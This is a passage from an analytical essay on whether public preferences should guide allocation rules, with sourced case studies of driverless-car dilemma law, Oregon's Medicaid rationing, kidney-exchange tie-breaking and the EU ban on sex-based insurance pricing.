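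Parliament put the ban into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in July 2021. According to the Library of Congress's summary (2021), a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give the protection of human life the highest priority and, where harm to people is unavoidable, may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), refers only to "personal characteristics" in the clause and gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples in the explanatory notes. The ban therefore probably also covers ethnicity and social status.

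A manufacturer has to declare that its vehicle meets these requirements, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority then decides whether to approve it. The section applies to driverless vehicles in officially approved areas. The government's main example was shuttle buses, and it expected that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. So the people affected at first would mostly be passengers and other road users, not car buyers who could choose a different model.

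The table compares how each approach treats differences between the possible victims.

| Difference | Averaged votes | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Section 1e, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or sex | Counts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Social status | Counts | Not listed | Probably forbidden |
| Human or animal | Counts | Humans first | Humans first |
| Number of people | Counts | Partly unresolved | Not settled |
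| Passenger or pedestrian | Counts | People creating the risk may not sacrifice others | Not settled |
| Crossing legally or not | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Going by the surveys, the ban overrules a popular preference only on age, if at all.

### Whether the car should save the larger group

Suppose a car will kill three people unless it swerves and kills one person who was in no danger. Section 1e neither requires nor forbids the swerve. The government left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, explaining that lawmakers can't evaluate every possible dilemma in advance, so a general rule for programmers was more suitable.

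The commission itself had not fully agreed. It accepted one argument for minimising the number of victims, that nobody knows in advance who they will be. If a program lowers the risk for every road user equally, then at the time of programming it is in the interest of everyone, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

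But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and said that people have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others. It allowed that the answer might differ when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Its members reached no consensus on such cases and recommended further study.

The vaccination argument depends on everyone's risk falling equally, and a rule to save the larger group may not meet that condition. Someone who usually walks alone benefits less from the rule than someone who usually travels in a full minibus, because the lone walker is more often in the group the car sacrifices. Both may still be safer than they would be among human drivers.

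Legal critics of the German approach object that the 2006 ruling concerned a decision to kill particular people already on board a plane. Road users all face similar risks, and a car can usually estimate only the probability of a collision and of an injury. The critics therefore see choosing the path with the lowest expected harm as closer to setting a speed limit than to shooting down an airliner. They add that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and that a car that stays in its lane or chooses at random will kill more people over time than one that saves the larger group.

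Most German legal scholars reject this conclusion because they read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on sacrificing some people to save others. The critics' argument is strongest where the danger is uncertain for everyone, and weaker when the car can predict that swerving will almost certainly kill a bystander, which is much more like the case of the plane.

Whichever side is right, the law doesn't settle the question, so manufacturers decide it instead of voters or parliament. A German manufacturer may be able to program its cars to save more people, as most people prefer, but it could also program them to stay in lane.

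The government did close one such gap with a decree of June 2022, which bars driverless cars from ranking the safety of people outside the car below that of the people inside. A Mercedes representative had previously said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

### Unequal risk without unequal treatment

A car can comply with section 1e and still be more dangerous for some people than for others. Suppose its sensors miss one in every 10,000 adults who step into its path and two in every 10,000 children. The car never compares the value of their lives, but a child is twice as likely to go undetected. As with Breeze's dating algorithm, this could be indirect discrimination if the manufacturer could not justify the difference. Section 1e doesn't cover this case because it deals only with how the car chooses between lives already in danger.

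To find such a gap, the manufacturer has to label the people in its test recordings by age and any other characteristic that might affect detection. A company that avoids all such data to look impartial will not discover that its sensors work badly for children.

The ban applies only once a danger to life is unavoidable. Before that point, a car may recognise a child on the kerb and slow down earlier than it would for an adult, because children are more likely to run into the road. A car that couldn't tell children from adults would have to slow down early for everyone or put children at higher risk.

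A person's risk also depends on where they are on the road and for how long. A car that always stays in its lane applies the same rule to everybody, but someone who needs twelve seconds to cross is exposed for 50% longer than someone who needs eight. Slow walkers are often old or disabled, so more of the rule's victims may come from those groups even though it never mentions age or disability.

Minimising deaths can conflict with the ban more directly. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die in a collision at the same speed, so a car that had to hit one of them would minimise expected deaths by sparing the elderly person. But the car would then be relying on age or physical constitution, which German law forbids in such a choice. In this case the ban removes a protection that the old would otherwise have had. The example is still somewhat theoretical, because cars cannot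 yet confidently predict injuries to particular pedestrians.

Detecting children less reliably than adults is morally different from ranking their lives lower, because nobody has decided that children matter less. Engineers can also reduce the gap with better sensors or lower speeds, without shifting the danger onto someone else. But a manufacturer that has measured the gap and sells the car unchanged can no longer call it accidental.

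### European and British rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the European Union adopted a ban much like Germany's. Under Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles may not weigh unavoidable risks to human life by personal characteristics, or put the safety of their occupants above that of people outside. A vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should also, under the annex, take account of how vulnerable road users are. Like the German law, the annex does not explicitly settle whether a vehicle should save the larger group.

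The ban remained in place through 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 left Annex II unchanged. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the EU had allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. The Commission decided to lift this limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

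The new requirements for these parking systems are that a car must avoid every collision with road users who cross or stand in its path. They do not specify whom to hit. This approach resembles another of the German commission's rules, under which engineers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. Dilemmas are easier to prevent at parking speed than on a main road.

The amendment also comes closer than the ban to addressing unequal detection. Manufacturers must specify the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind curves and on ramps. This should help small children. But the European Commission lets manufacturers choose the size, and the tests do not compare detection rates for different groups of people.

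Further changes may come from the United Nations, whose vehicle rules the EU is following more and more closely. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, sets common approval requirements for automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries.

Britain's main statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, contains no equivalent ban. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what those principles should include. It aims to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

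A standard of that kind could permit unequal risks if regulators checked only total deaths. Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's annual traffic deaths from 100 to 60, while deaths among children rose from five to eight. The cars would be much safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous for children.

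## Health rationing: Oregon's survey and kidney exchange

A self-driving car might never have to choose between people, but a health programme with a fixed budget regularly does, because money spent on one treatment can't be spent on another. In 1990 officials in Oregon asked the public to help them choose. The federal government rejected the resulting plan in 1992, partly because it thought the public's answers were biased against disabled people. In a later simulation of kidney allocation, researchers used public preferences only to choose between plans that gave the same number of people a transplant.

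Respondents to Oregon's survey rated how bad various conditions would be if they had them, which is closer to a taste than to a moral preference. Officials then turned those ratings into a rule for treating other people, though nobody in Oregon had voted to put disabled people last.

### How the ratings entered the ranking

Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund together, pays for the health care of poor Americans. Oregon wanted to extend it to almost everyone below the poverty line and to save money by dropping the least important treatments. In 1989 the legislature created a commission of eleven people, including five doctors, to rank treatments. The commission ranked 709 pairs of a condition and a treatment, and the legislature agreed to fund the top 587.

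The commission's telephone survey reached a random sample of 1,001 Oregonians. They scored 29 symptoms and limitations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health), imagining each one as permanent. The Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, explains how the commission converted each answer into a weight:

weight = −(score for the best state of health − score for the condition) / 100

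A respondent who rated the best state 100 and life with a wheelchair 60 produced a weight of −0.40. The commission averaged these weights over all respondents, which gave −0.373 for using a wheelchair or walker under one's own control and −0.055 for wearing glasses.

On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the value of living with a condition was 1 plus the condition's weight, so life with a wheelchair was worth 0.627. Doctors estimated how likely patients were to end up in each state with and without treatment. The net benefit of a treatment was the average value with it minus the average value without it.

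The commission first combined net benefit and cost in a single formula. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (DiPrete and Coffman) reports that this ranked cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth displaced by thumb-sucking, above treatments for very serious illnesses. So the commission sorted the pairs into 17 categories, ranked the categories by importance, and used net benefit only to order the pairs within each category. Finally, the commissioners moved pairs by hand when the result looked wrong.

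In an invented example, two treatments in the same category are for illnesses that are always fatal if untreated. Treatment A saves every patient, but they need a wheelchair afterwards. Treatment B saves 80 of every 100 patients but leaves them with seizures or blackouts, a condition with a weight of −0.114.

- Net benefit of A: 1.00 × (1 − 0.373) = 0.627
- Net benefit of B: 0.80 × (1 − 0.114) = 0.709

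Treatment B ranks higher even though it saves fewer people. If the budget covers B but not the other treatment, patients who would have survived in a wheelchair die.

The low weight for seizures is probably an accident of the questionnaire. Respondents never rated seizures alone. The commission subtracted the score for a severely disabled person in a nursing home from the score for the same person with seizures as well, and the second score was only slightly worse. In the Californian survey that Oregon had adapted, loss of consciousness had a weight of −0.407 and using a wheelchair −0.060. With those numbers, A scores 0.940 and B 0.474. (The Californian wheelchair question also covered people who merely limped, which explains some of the gap.)

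The list ranked treatments rather than people, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same priority as anyone else with appendicitis. The ratings harmed patients whose treatment would leave them disabled. The categories also harmed these patients, because preventing death with full recovery ranked above preventing death without it, regardless of how survey respondents viewed wheelchair use.

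### Why the federal government refused

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. On 3 August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused, citing the new Americans with Disabilities Act. HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the list was based on the assumption that a disabled person's life was worth less than other people's. It objected to the survey because people without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. It also objected to the commissioners' manual adjustments, which partly reflected values raised at public meetings, such as "ability to function". Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, reports that 93% of the people at those meetings were white and 70% had been to college, although the plan concerned health care for the poor.

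Oregon's lawyers didn't deny that the survey let bias in, but argued that it had little effect on the final list. HHS replied by citing Oregon's own analysis, which substituted a constant value of 0.5 for the survey's values. More than 120 services moved at least 30 places on the list, more than 50 moved at least 50 places, and one moved 161.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, nevertheless concluded that net benefit had not been an important influence on the final order. The two findings are compatible, because the survey affected the order but less than the commissioners' judgment did. Fifty services are about 7% of the list, whereas Roggin reports that the commissioners had moved 40% of the pairs by hand by at least 50 places. HHS's figures don't show how many of the services that moved were for disabled patients, or whether those moved up or down.

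HHS also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis except when alcohol had caused it. HHS saw no medical reason for the difference and counted alcoholism as a disability, so it treated the exclusion as discrimination. It suggested that Oregon follow Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, which covered these transplants if a patient had enough social support to help with alcohol rehabilitation.

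### What people with experience said

Oregon's interviewers also asked respondents whether they had ever had each condition. The table shows how much people with and without that experience thought some of the conditions took away from a perfect life, which scored 1.

| Condition | Never had it | Had it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair or walker under own control | 0.385 | 0.238 |
| Bed, or wheelchair controlled by someone else | 0.564 | 0.504 |
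| Trouble with alcohol or drugs | 0.460 | 0.396 |
| Needing help to eat or use the toilet | 0.104 | 0.147 |

The Office of Technology Assessment found twelve statistically significant differences between the groups, and in all twelve the people with experience of the condition rated it less harshly. In the last row of the table they rated it more harshly, but only 40 people had needed that kind of help, and the difference was not significant.

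This supports HHS's claim, but only 78 respondents had used a wheelchair or walker, and some of them may have needed one for only a few weeks after an operation. The ratings also don't establish why the groups differ. People without a disability may misjudge what it is like, or people who have one may have adapted and lowered their expectations. Either way, the average rating mostly came from people who had never lived with the condition.

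Using the ratings of people with experience would have had mixed effects on disabled patients. It raises the value of saving someone who will then need a wheelchair from 0.615 to 0.762. But it lowers the value of a treatment that spares someone from needing one from 0.385 to 0.238, because the treatment removes a smaller problem. The Office of Technology Assessment recalculated a version of the list ordered by category and net benefit, and found that 45 pairs moved by ten places or more, while three gained funding and three lost it.

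### What changed before approval

HHS told Oregon to redo the rankings without the survey or the commissioners' judgments about quality of life and ability to function. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the Oregon plan, write that the commission could then use only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* recounts that the federal government asked for further changes after a Justice Department opinion in January 1993. The government approved the plan in March, when the list had 688 treatments. Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reports that 71 disability and other advocacy groups had written to President Clinton to oppose the plan.

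The lawyer Alexander Capron, quoted by Roggin, objected that HHS's test with the constant value falsely implies that anyone "would regard all possible outcomes as equally beneficial." If every condition has a value of 0.5, a treatment that takes a patient from being bedridden to needing only glasses counts as having no benefit. Ranking by deaths prevented and cost has a similar defect. Hip replacements and migraine drugs rarely prevent deaths, so only their cost would distinguish them, although patients care a great deal about pain and being able to walk.

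DiPrete and Coffman say that once the objective measures of health were gone, the commissioners relied more on their own subjective judgment, which brought back many of the values from the meetings and the survey. The correction was therefore less complete than it looks. Officials had removed numbers that outsiders could check for bias, but the views behind those numbers could still influence the list.

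In 2006 the commission completed a new method that explicitly scored suffering and gave up to five extra points to conditions affecting vulnerable groups, including people dependent on alcohol or drugs. The method used cost only to break ties.

In 2022, the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, wrote that Oregon had confirmed it still used the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The council called the measure discriminatory (NCD, 2022). According to the Oregon Health Authority (2026), federal permission for the list ends by 1 January 2027. The list will then lose its main function, because the state won't be able to refuse a treatment based on its rank.

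### The kidney experiment

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Finding the best set of swaps is too hard to do by hand, so several countries use an algorithm. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tested a way to add the public's priorities to such an algorithm.

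The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a paid-work website, which characteristics should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Age had the most support, with 80 people for and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Next came health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). Most participants did not consider race acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the next survey. This step excludes some preferences before anyone measures them, but it relies on participants to reject the right ones, and these participants accepted age.

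A second group of 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairings. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

The researchers gave each type of patient a score p, chosen so that the probability of participants preferring patient i to patient j is as close as possible to:

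p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the 70-year-old who was otherwise the same scored 0.070. The model predicts that 1 / 1.070, or about 93% of participants, would choose the younger patient. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, so about 60% would be expected to choose that patient over the 70-year-old who rarely drank. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer scored lowest, at 0.003.

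Everyone judged the same pairs, so these percentages are closer to real majorities than the Moral Machine's averages. But participants still had to choose one patient, with no option to give both an equal chance.

### Using the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues had not asked whether one young patient should come before two old ones, so they didn't use the scores to decide it. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the plan with the highest total patient score among those that achieve this number.

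Suppose one patient can swap donors with either of two others, aged 30 and 70. Either swap produces two transplants, so the program uses the scores to choose between them, and the 30-year-old gets the kidney. If another plan could save three people, all aged 70, the program would choose it instead.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The program matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match when the program ignored the scores, but when it used them, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring.

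Ties were therefore common. The difference was almost entirely among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The exchange can't match all of these pairs, so it often has to choose between them. A patient who loses one tie can stay in the pool but may lose the next for the same reason. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed, because a slight preference was enough to decide a tie, as with the averaged crash votes.

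The researchers do not recommend using these scores on real patients. They say their participants may not represent the public, and that doctors, patients and donors should have a say. An American exchange that adopted the scores might also face the objection HHS made to Oregon's liver rule, since the scores would break ties against heavy drinkers without evidence that a transplant would help them less.

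### Comparing the remedies

Removing a criterion gives the clearest protection against discrimination. Removing age or drinking from a kidney exchange doesn't reduce the number of transplants, because the program still finds the largest possible number. It could then break ties by lottery, giving the 70-year-old in the example an even chance instead of none. Removing quality of life in Oregon's case would do more harm, because improving it is also the main reason for treating anyone whose illness isn't fatal.

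Using the public's ratings only to break ties would have worked better in Oregon than in the kidney exchange. If the commission had ranked treatments first by lives saved, treatment A would have come above treatment B however the public rated wheelchairs. Most treatments for pain or immobility would have tied at zero lives saved, and the ratings would have then provided the information Capron wanted to keep. A problem remains when two treatments save the same number of people but only one leaves them disabled. The commission could have ordered those treatments by cost or at random.

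Using patients' own ratings instead of the public's also makes sense for Oregon, because it addresses the error HHS identified. The commission would have needed a much larger sample of disabled people and would have had to accept that some disability treatments would rank lower. Using patients' ratings would not help in the kidney exchange. Patients know better than the public what their own lives are like, but the choice between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old depends on what each is owed, and the patients have a personal stake in the answer.

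## Insurance: charging men and women the same price

Respondents to Oregon's survey may have been wrong about what life in a wheelchair is like, but British people who thought young women should pay less for car insurance had their facts right, since young women have fewer serious crashes than young men. The European Union's Court of Justice still ruled in March 2011 that insurers must charge both sexes the same. According to YouGov's *Charging women less is right* (2011), published two days later, 53% of the British public thought the lower price for young women was right and 32% called it discrimination.

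The same poll makes it less clear that the ruling corrected a popular preference, because more people opposed sex-based prices than supported them when women paid more. The ban narrowed the gap between men's and women's car premiums but did not close it, because insurers may still use other facts about drivers that partly reveal their sex.

### How insurers set a price

An insurer can't tell which of its customers will crash, so it sorts them into groups by characteristics such as age and type of car. It estimates the average cost of claims in each group and charges each member that average plus something for expenses and profit. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010), which advised the court to ban sex-based prices, still accepted that insurers have to rely on groups because exact predictions about individuals are difficult or impossible.

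Suppose an insurer has 300 male and 300 female customers, with expected claims of £900 for each man and £600 for each woman. Leaving out expenses and profit, the single price that covers all the claims is:

(300 × 900 + 300 × 600) / 600 = £750

Men save £150 and women pay £150 more, a rise of 25%. If a third of the women then leave, the price has to go up:

(300 × 900 + 200 × 600) / 500 = £780

The women who stay now pay £180 more than they cost to insure, which gives them a stronger reason to leave too. If all the women left, the price would reach £900 and the men would have gained nothing. The law requires drivers to have insurance, which makes leaving harder.

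An annuity gives a retired person an income until death in return for a lump sum, so women cost insurers more because they live longer on average. Suppose each customer pays in £100,000, and men live another 20 years on average and women another 25. Ignoring interest, separate rates give a man £5,000 a year and a woman £4,000. With equal numbers of men and women, a single rate gives everyone £4,444 a year. The average woman then collects about £111,000 in total and the average man about £89,000, so an insurer can equalise either the yearly income or the expected total, but not both.

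### The exemption and why the court struck it down

The European Commission proposed a ban on sex-based insurance prices in 2003. As Mabbett recounts in *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex in insurance?*, the Commission later dropped the ban for a compromise that required insurers to publish the statistics behind their prices. The resulting law, Directive 2004/113, prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. But Article 5(2) let governments exempt types of insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state allowed sex-based pricing for at least one type of insurance.

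Belgium used the exemption only for life insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the national law, and that court asked the EU's judges whether the exemption was valid. All six governments that took part in the case defended the exemption, as did the Commission and the Council, the body of national ministers that had adopted the directive.

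The Council argued that men and women are not in comparable situations if their risks differ, so an insurer may treat them differently. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the judges replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was to make premiums the same for both sexes, and lawmakers had called departures from that rule "exemptions" in the preamble, so they had already assumed that men and women were comparable. The exemption had no end date and could defeat that purpose indefinitely, which was incompatible with the bans on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

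The judges only held the lawmakers to their own aim, without deciding whether accurate statistics can ever justify charging men and women differently. One could object that the same lawmakers wrote the exemption, so their aim may have been equal prices except where the data showed a real difference. Kokott noted that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive.

The ban also applied less widely than Kokott had proposed. She wanted existing contracts to become sex-neutral after three years, because a life insurance policy can run for decades. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) limited the rule to new contracts. An offer made before 21 December 2012 but accepted afterwards had to comply, but an old policy that renewed automatically did not. *Injustice by Generalization*, a critique of the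 judgment in the *German Law Journal*, describes customers rushing to sign cheaper contracts under the old rules in the autumn of 2012.

### When a generalisation is true

Kokott, unlike the judges, addressed the use of statistics directly. An insurer could not charge people more for health cover because their skin colour gives them a higher risk of skin cancer, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination. People have no influence over either characteristic. They can't influence their age either, but age changes, so a young driver who pays more now can expect to pay less later, while a man who pays more because of his sex can't expect that.

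Kokott also argued that insurers often use sex as a proxy for other things, such as work, diet, drinking and exercise, which heavily affect how long people live. Sex is much easier to record and check than any of these, but Kokott did not accept convenience as a justification for direct discrimination. Some customers would have to pay more, but Kokott did not accept that as a justification either, since others would normally pay less.

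In support, Kokott cited *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court considered a pension scheme that took about 15% more from women's wages than from men's because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed that average, but many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid the higher contribution too. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individual employees, so an employer can't treat a woman worse because of a generalisation about women, even if the generalisation is true.

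The problem with this argument is that all insurance prices rely on generalisations. A careful 19-year-old pays for the crashes of careless 19-year-olds. Under a single price, a careful young woman also pays for the crashes of careless young men, which is why Simon Douglas of AA Insurance called the European rule "patently unfair" in Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*. The justices in *Manhart* noted that lower-risk people always subsidise higher-risk people in group insurance, and that employers commonly insure fit and unfit workers on the same terms.

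People who oppose sex-based pricing but accept pricing by age or postcode cannot object only that it judges people by a group average. They also have to claim that people should not have to pay for the average of their sex. Someone who accepts the same claim about race but not about sex has to explain the difference. The usual explanation is biological, but it works better for life expectancy than for driving, where insurers would ideally charge for how a person drives.

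The European and American rulings also cover different markets. *Manhart* dealt with an employer's pension scheme. The European Commission said *Test-Achats* does not affect workplace pensions, where another directive still allowed benefits to differ by sex if actuarial data justified it.

### A principle or a preferred outcome?

YouGov's two questions are useful together because women benefit from sex-based pricing in one and lose from it in the other. Overall, 35% of respondents thought it right to charge women more for annuities and 46% thought it wrong.

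| Answer | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to charge young women less for car insurance | 53% | 40% | 66% |
| Wrong to charge young women less for car insurance | 32% | 47% | 18% |
| Wrong to charge women more for annuities | 46% | 45% | 47% |

Someone who believes that prices should follow risk would approve of both differences, and someone who believes that sex should never affect a price would reject both. The public totals don't prove that anyone mixed the two principles. The 53% who approved of cheaper car insurance and the 46% who rejected more expensive annuities add up to 99%, so they could be entirely different people.

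At least 13% of women must have both approved of the lower car premium and rejected the higher annuity price, because the 66% who gave the first answer and the 47% who gave the second add up to 113%. The true share could be as high as 47%. Both answers favoured women. The same two figures for men add up to only 85%, so it is possible that no man gave both answers. Men also did not simply answer in their own interest, since 45% of them rejected an annuity difference that gives men a larger income.

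Someone could hold both of the women's answers on principle. Drivers can choose to be careful, but people can't do much about belonging to the longer-lived sex, so one might accept paying more for careless driving but not for a longer life expectancy. But the insurer didn't measure how carefully anyone drove. It charged a careful young man more than a reckless young woman whose other details were the same. YouGov also included a reason in the answer on cars, that women are less likely to have expensive accidents, which may have made the price difference sound like a reward for good driving.

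A less specific question produced a different result. MoneySavingExpert's *Should women and men pay the same for insurance?* (2011) asked readers of the consumer website whether it was acceptable to charge the sexes different amounts. Of the 4,710 men who voted, 63% said insurers should be allowed to price on risk. Readers chose whether to take part, so the result is weak evidence about British men in general. Still, men may accept risk pricing more readily as a general rule than when a pollster describes a case in which they pay more.

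Only the preference on car insurance had majority support, and that majority depended on women. Men leaned against the old prices, under which young men paid more. This resembles the dating site where most members of group A wanted a rule that group B opposed, except that the ban shifted the cost to women instead of removing it. On annuities, more of the public agreed with the court's decision than disagreed, but those who agreed were under half.

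The European Women's Lobby welcomed the ruling as a victory for fairness and solidarity, although most British women in the poll supported one of the practices it ended. According to HM Treasury, a British minister said the government was disappointed and expected the ruling to have a negative effect on consumers. The government still had to put the rule into national law.

### Forecasts and the first premiums

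AA Insurance forecast in March 2011 that young women's car premiums could rise by 25–30%, or as much as £400 a year, while men's could fall by about 10%. Pinsent Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says* reports that the Treasury expected women to pay over £900 million a year more in total for motor insurance. If insurers' costs and profits stay the same, most of that increase is offset by lower premiums for men.

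The economics consultancy Oxera studied the likely effects of charging men and women the same price in *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), a report for the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body. It argued that insurance markets work efficiently only if prices are based on risk. In an illustration Oxera drew from that work, insurers put more weight on other characteristics once they could no longer use sex.

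The first figures came from price-comparison websites. Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers from before and after the ban. After a month, the average quote had risen by 8% for women and fallen by 6% for men, and the gap between them had shrunk from 14% to 2%. Uswitch reported a 50% rise for women aged 17 and 18. A study described in Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) found a rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19.

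These figures support the forecasts of which way prices would move but are too rough to test the forecasts of how far. One estimate for the youngest women is more than twice the other. Both cover only the first few weeks, when, as Douglas put it, insurers were "stepping into the unknown". They also measure quotes rather than purchases, and a driver who gets an expensive quote can look for a cheaper insurer. The drivers who asked for quotes in January may also have differed from those who asked in December.

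Car premiums had fallen by 10.6% in the year to October 2012, and women had benefited more than men, according to Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012). That decline of less than 1% a month can't account for an 8% rise for women within weeks. But according to Actuarial Post, other changes in the insurance market were masking the ban's most extreme effects, so comparing quotes from before and after the ban doesn't isolate its effect.

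Newcastle University (2016) still described the evidence on the ruling's effects in the UK as limited. It also pointed out that the court never told insurers to raise women's prices, since they could have lowered men's. This is legally correct, but in the example with 600 customers, charging everyone the old women's price of £600 would lose £150 per customer. An insurer could do that only if it had a large profit margin to give up.

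### How other data can bring the difference back

Removing sex from a pricing formula makes any characteristic that differs between men and women more useful for predicting claims. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) illustrates this with two engine sizes.

| Engine | Women's price before | Men's price before | Share of drivers who are women | Single price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | £1,000 | £1,500 | 70% | £1,150 |
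| 3 litres | £2,000 | £3,000 | 30% | £2,700 |

Before the ban, the larger engine doubled the price for both women and men, so the engine itself accounted for the doubling. After the ban, each price is the average for everyone with that engine, and insurance for the larger engine costs 2.35 times as much. The ratio rose from 2 to 2.35 because a driver with a large engine is probably a man, so engine size has become a proxy for sex.

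If the two engine sizes are equally common, the average man paid £1,250 more than the average woman before the ban and £620 more after it. Individuals can do better or worse than these averages. A woman with a three-litre car now pays £2,700 instead of £2,000, partly because men often buy such cars. A man with a one-litre car saves £350.

Oxera also calculated prices that keep the larger engine exactly twice as expensive to insure, at £2,500 against £1,250 for the smaller one. These would reduce the gap between what the average man and the average woman pay to £500, all of it due to men's preference for larger engines. Oxera called these prices unsustainable. They bring in £50 less per driver than the original prices did. An insurer could make up the shortfall by raising both prices by about 2.7%, but it would then charge £1,283 for small engines when £1,150 would cover their average claims.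 A competitor could charge less for small engines and leave the insurer with the more expensive drivers.

The European Commission said that insurers may still use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. Engine size passes this test, but a driver's height or weight does not, presumably because it would serve mainly to identify men. The test determines whether insurers may use a factor, but not how much the factor may affect the price. In Oxera's example, the sex difference returns through the size of that effect.

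An insurer needs to know its customers' sex to separate the engine's own effect from the effect of sex. Breeze, the dating app, couldn't check its algorithm this way because it had no ethnicity data. But the Commission's guidelines let insurers keep collecting data on sex for internal purposes, as long as it doesn't change what an individual pays.

Insurers may also aim their advertising at one sex. If the insurer in the first example attracted two women for every man, its break-even price would fall from £750 to £700. It couldn't refuse a man who asked for the same policy, but few men might hear of it.

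Insurers can now look for proxies in far more data than engine sizes. *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) mentions Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance when a customer's house number included a letter. It warns that machine learning can find many such correlations, and that an insurer could disadvantage a protected group without intending to. Insurers can measure driving more directly with a tracker in the car. This addresses Kokott's objection that sex stands in for behaviour, but customers must accept being monitored.

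### What Dutch respondents found unfair

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked 999 Dutch adults from a paid online panel to rate pricing methods of this kind. For each method, respondents rated the statement "I think this practice is fair" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Only two methods, tracking how a customer drives and using the car's maximum speed, averaged above the midpoint of 3. Pricing by sex averaged below it.

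Respondents generally found a pricing method fairer when they thought customers could influence the premium and when they saw the logic of the method. On average they considered sex an illogical basis for a premium, although insurers had used it for the same reason that 53% of the British public accepted in 2011. They also objected to side effects. They gave a mean fairness score of only 1.78 to burglary insurance that cost more in high-crime areas and therefore cost poorer people more on average. This suggests that many people would not be satisfied by a rule that removes a characteristic from the formula but leaves its effect on prices.

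As with the Moral Machine, an average doesn't show what the majority thought. If 60% had agreed that sex-based pricing was fair (4) and 40% had completely disagreed (1), the score would be only 2.8. The survey also measured stated opinions rather than purchases, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone might call a discount unfair and still take it.

The two surveys differ in too many ways besides their dates to show that the public came to accept the court's view over fourteen years. YouGov asked British people to choose between two positions on a price difference that favoured young women, and gave them a reason for the difference. The Dutch researchers asked how fair it was to use sex in setting prices, without giving that reason, and their sample was not fully representative even of the Netherlands.

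Dutch opinion may never have matched British opinion. According to the European Commission, the Netherlands already barred sex-based car premiums before Test-Achats, while Britain allowed them. To find out whether British people changed their minds, researchers would need to ask a new British sample YouGov's original questions. Ideally they would include the annuity question, since a general move towards equal treatment should raise opposition to both price differences.

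## Customers' preferences in discrimination law and on online platforms

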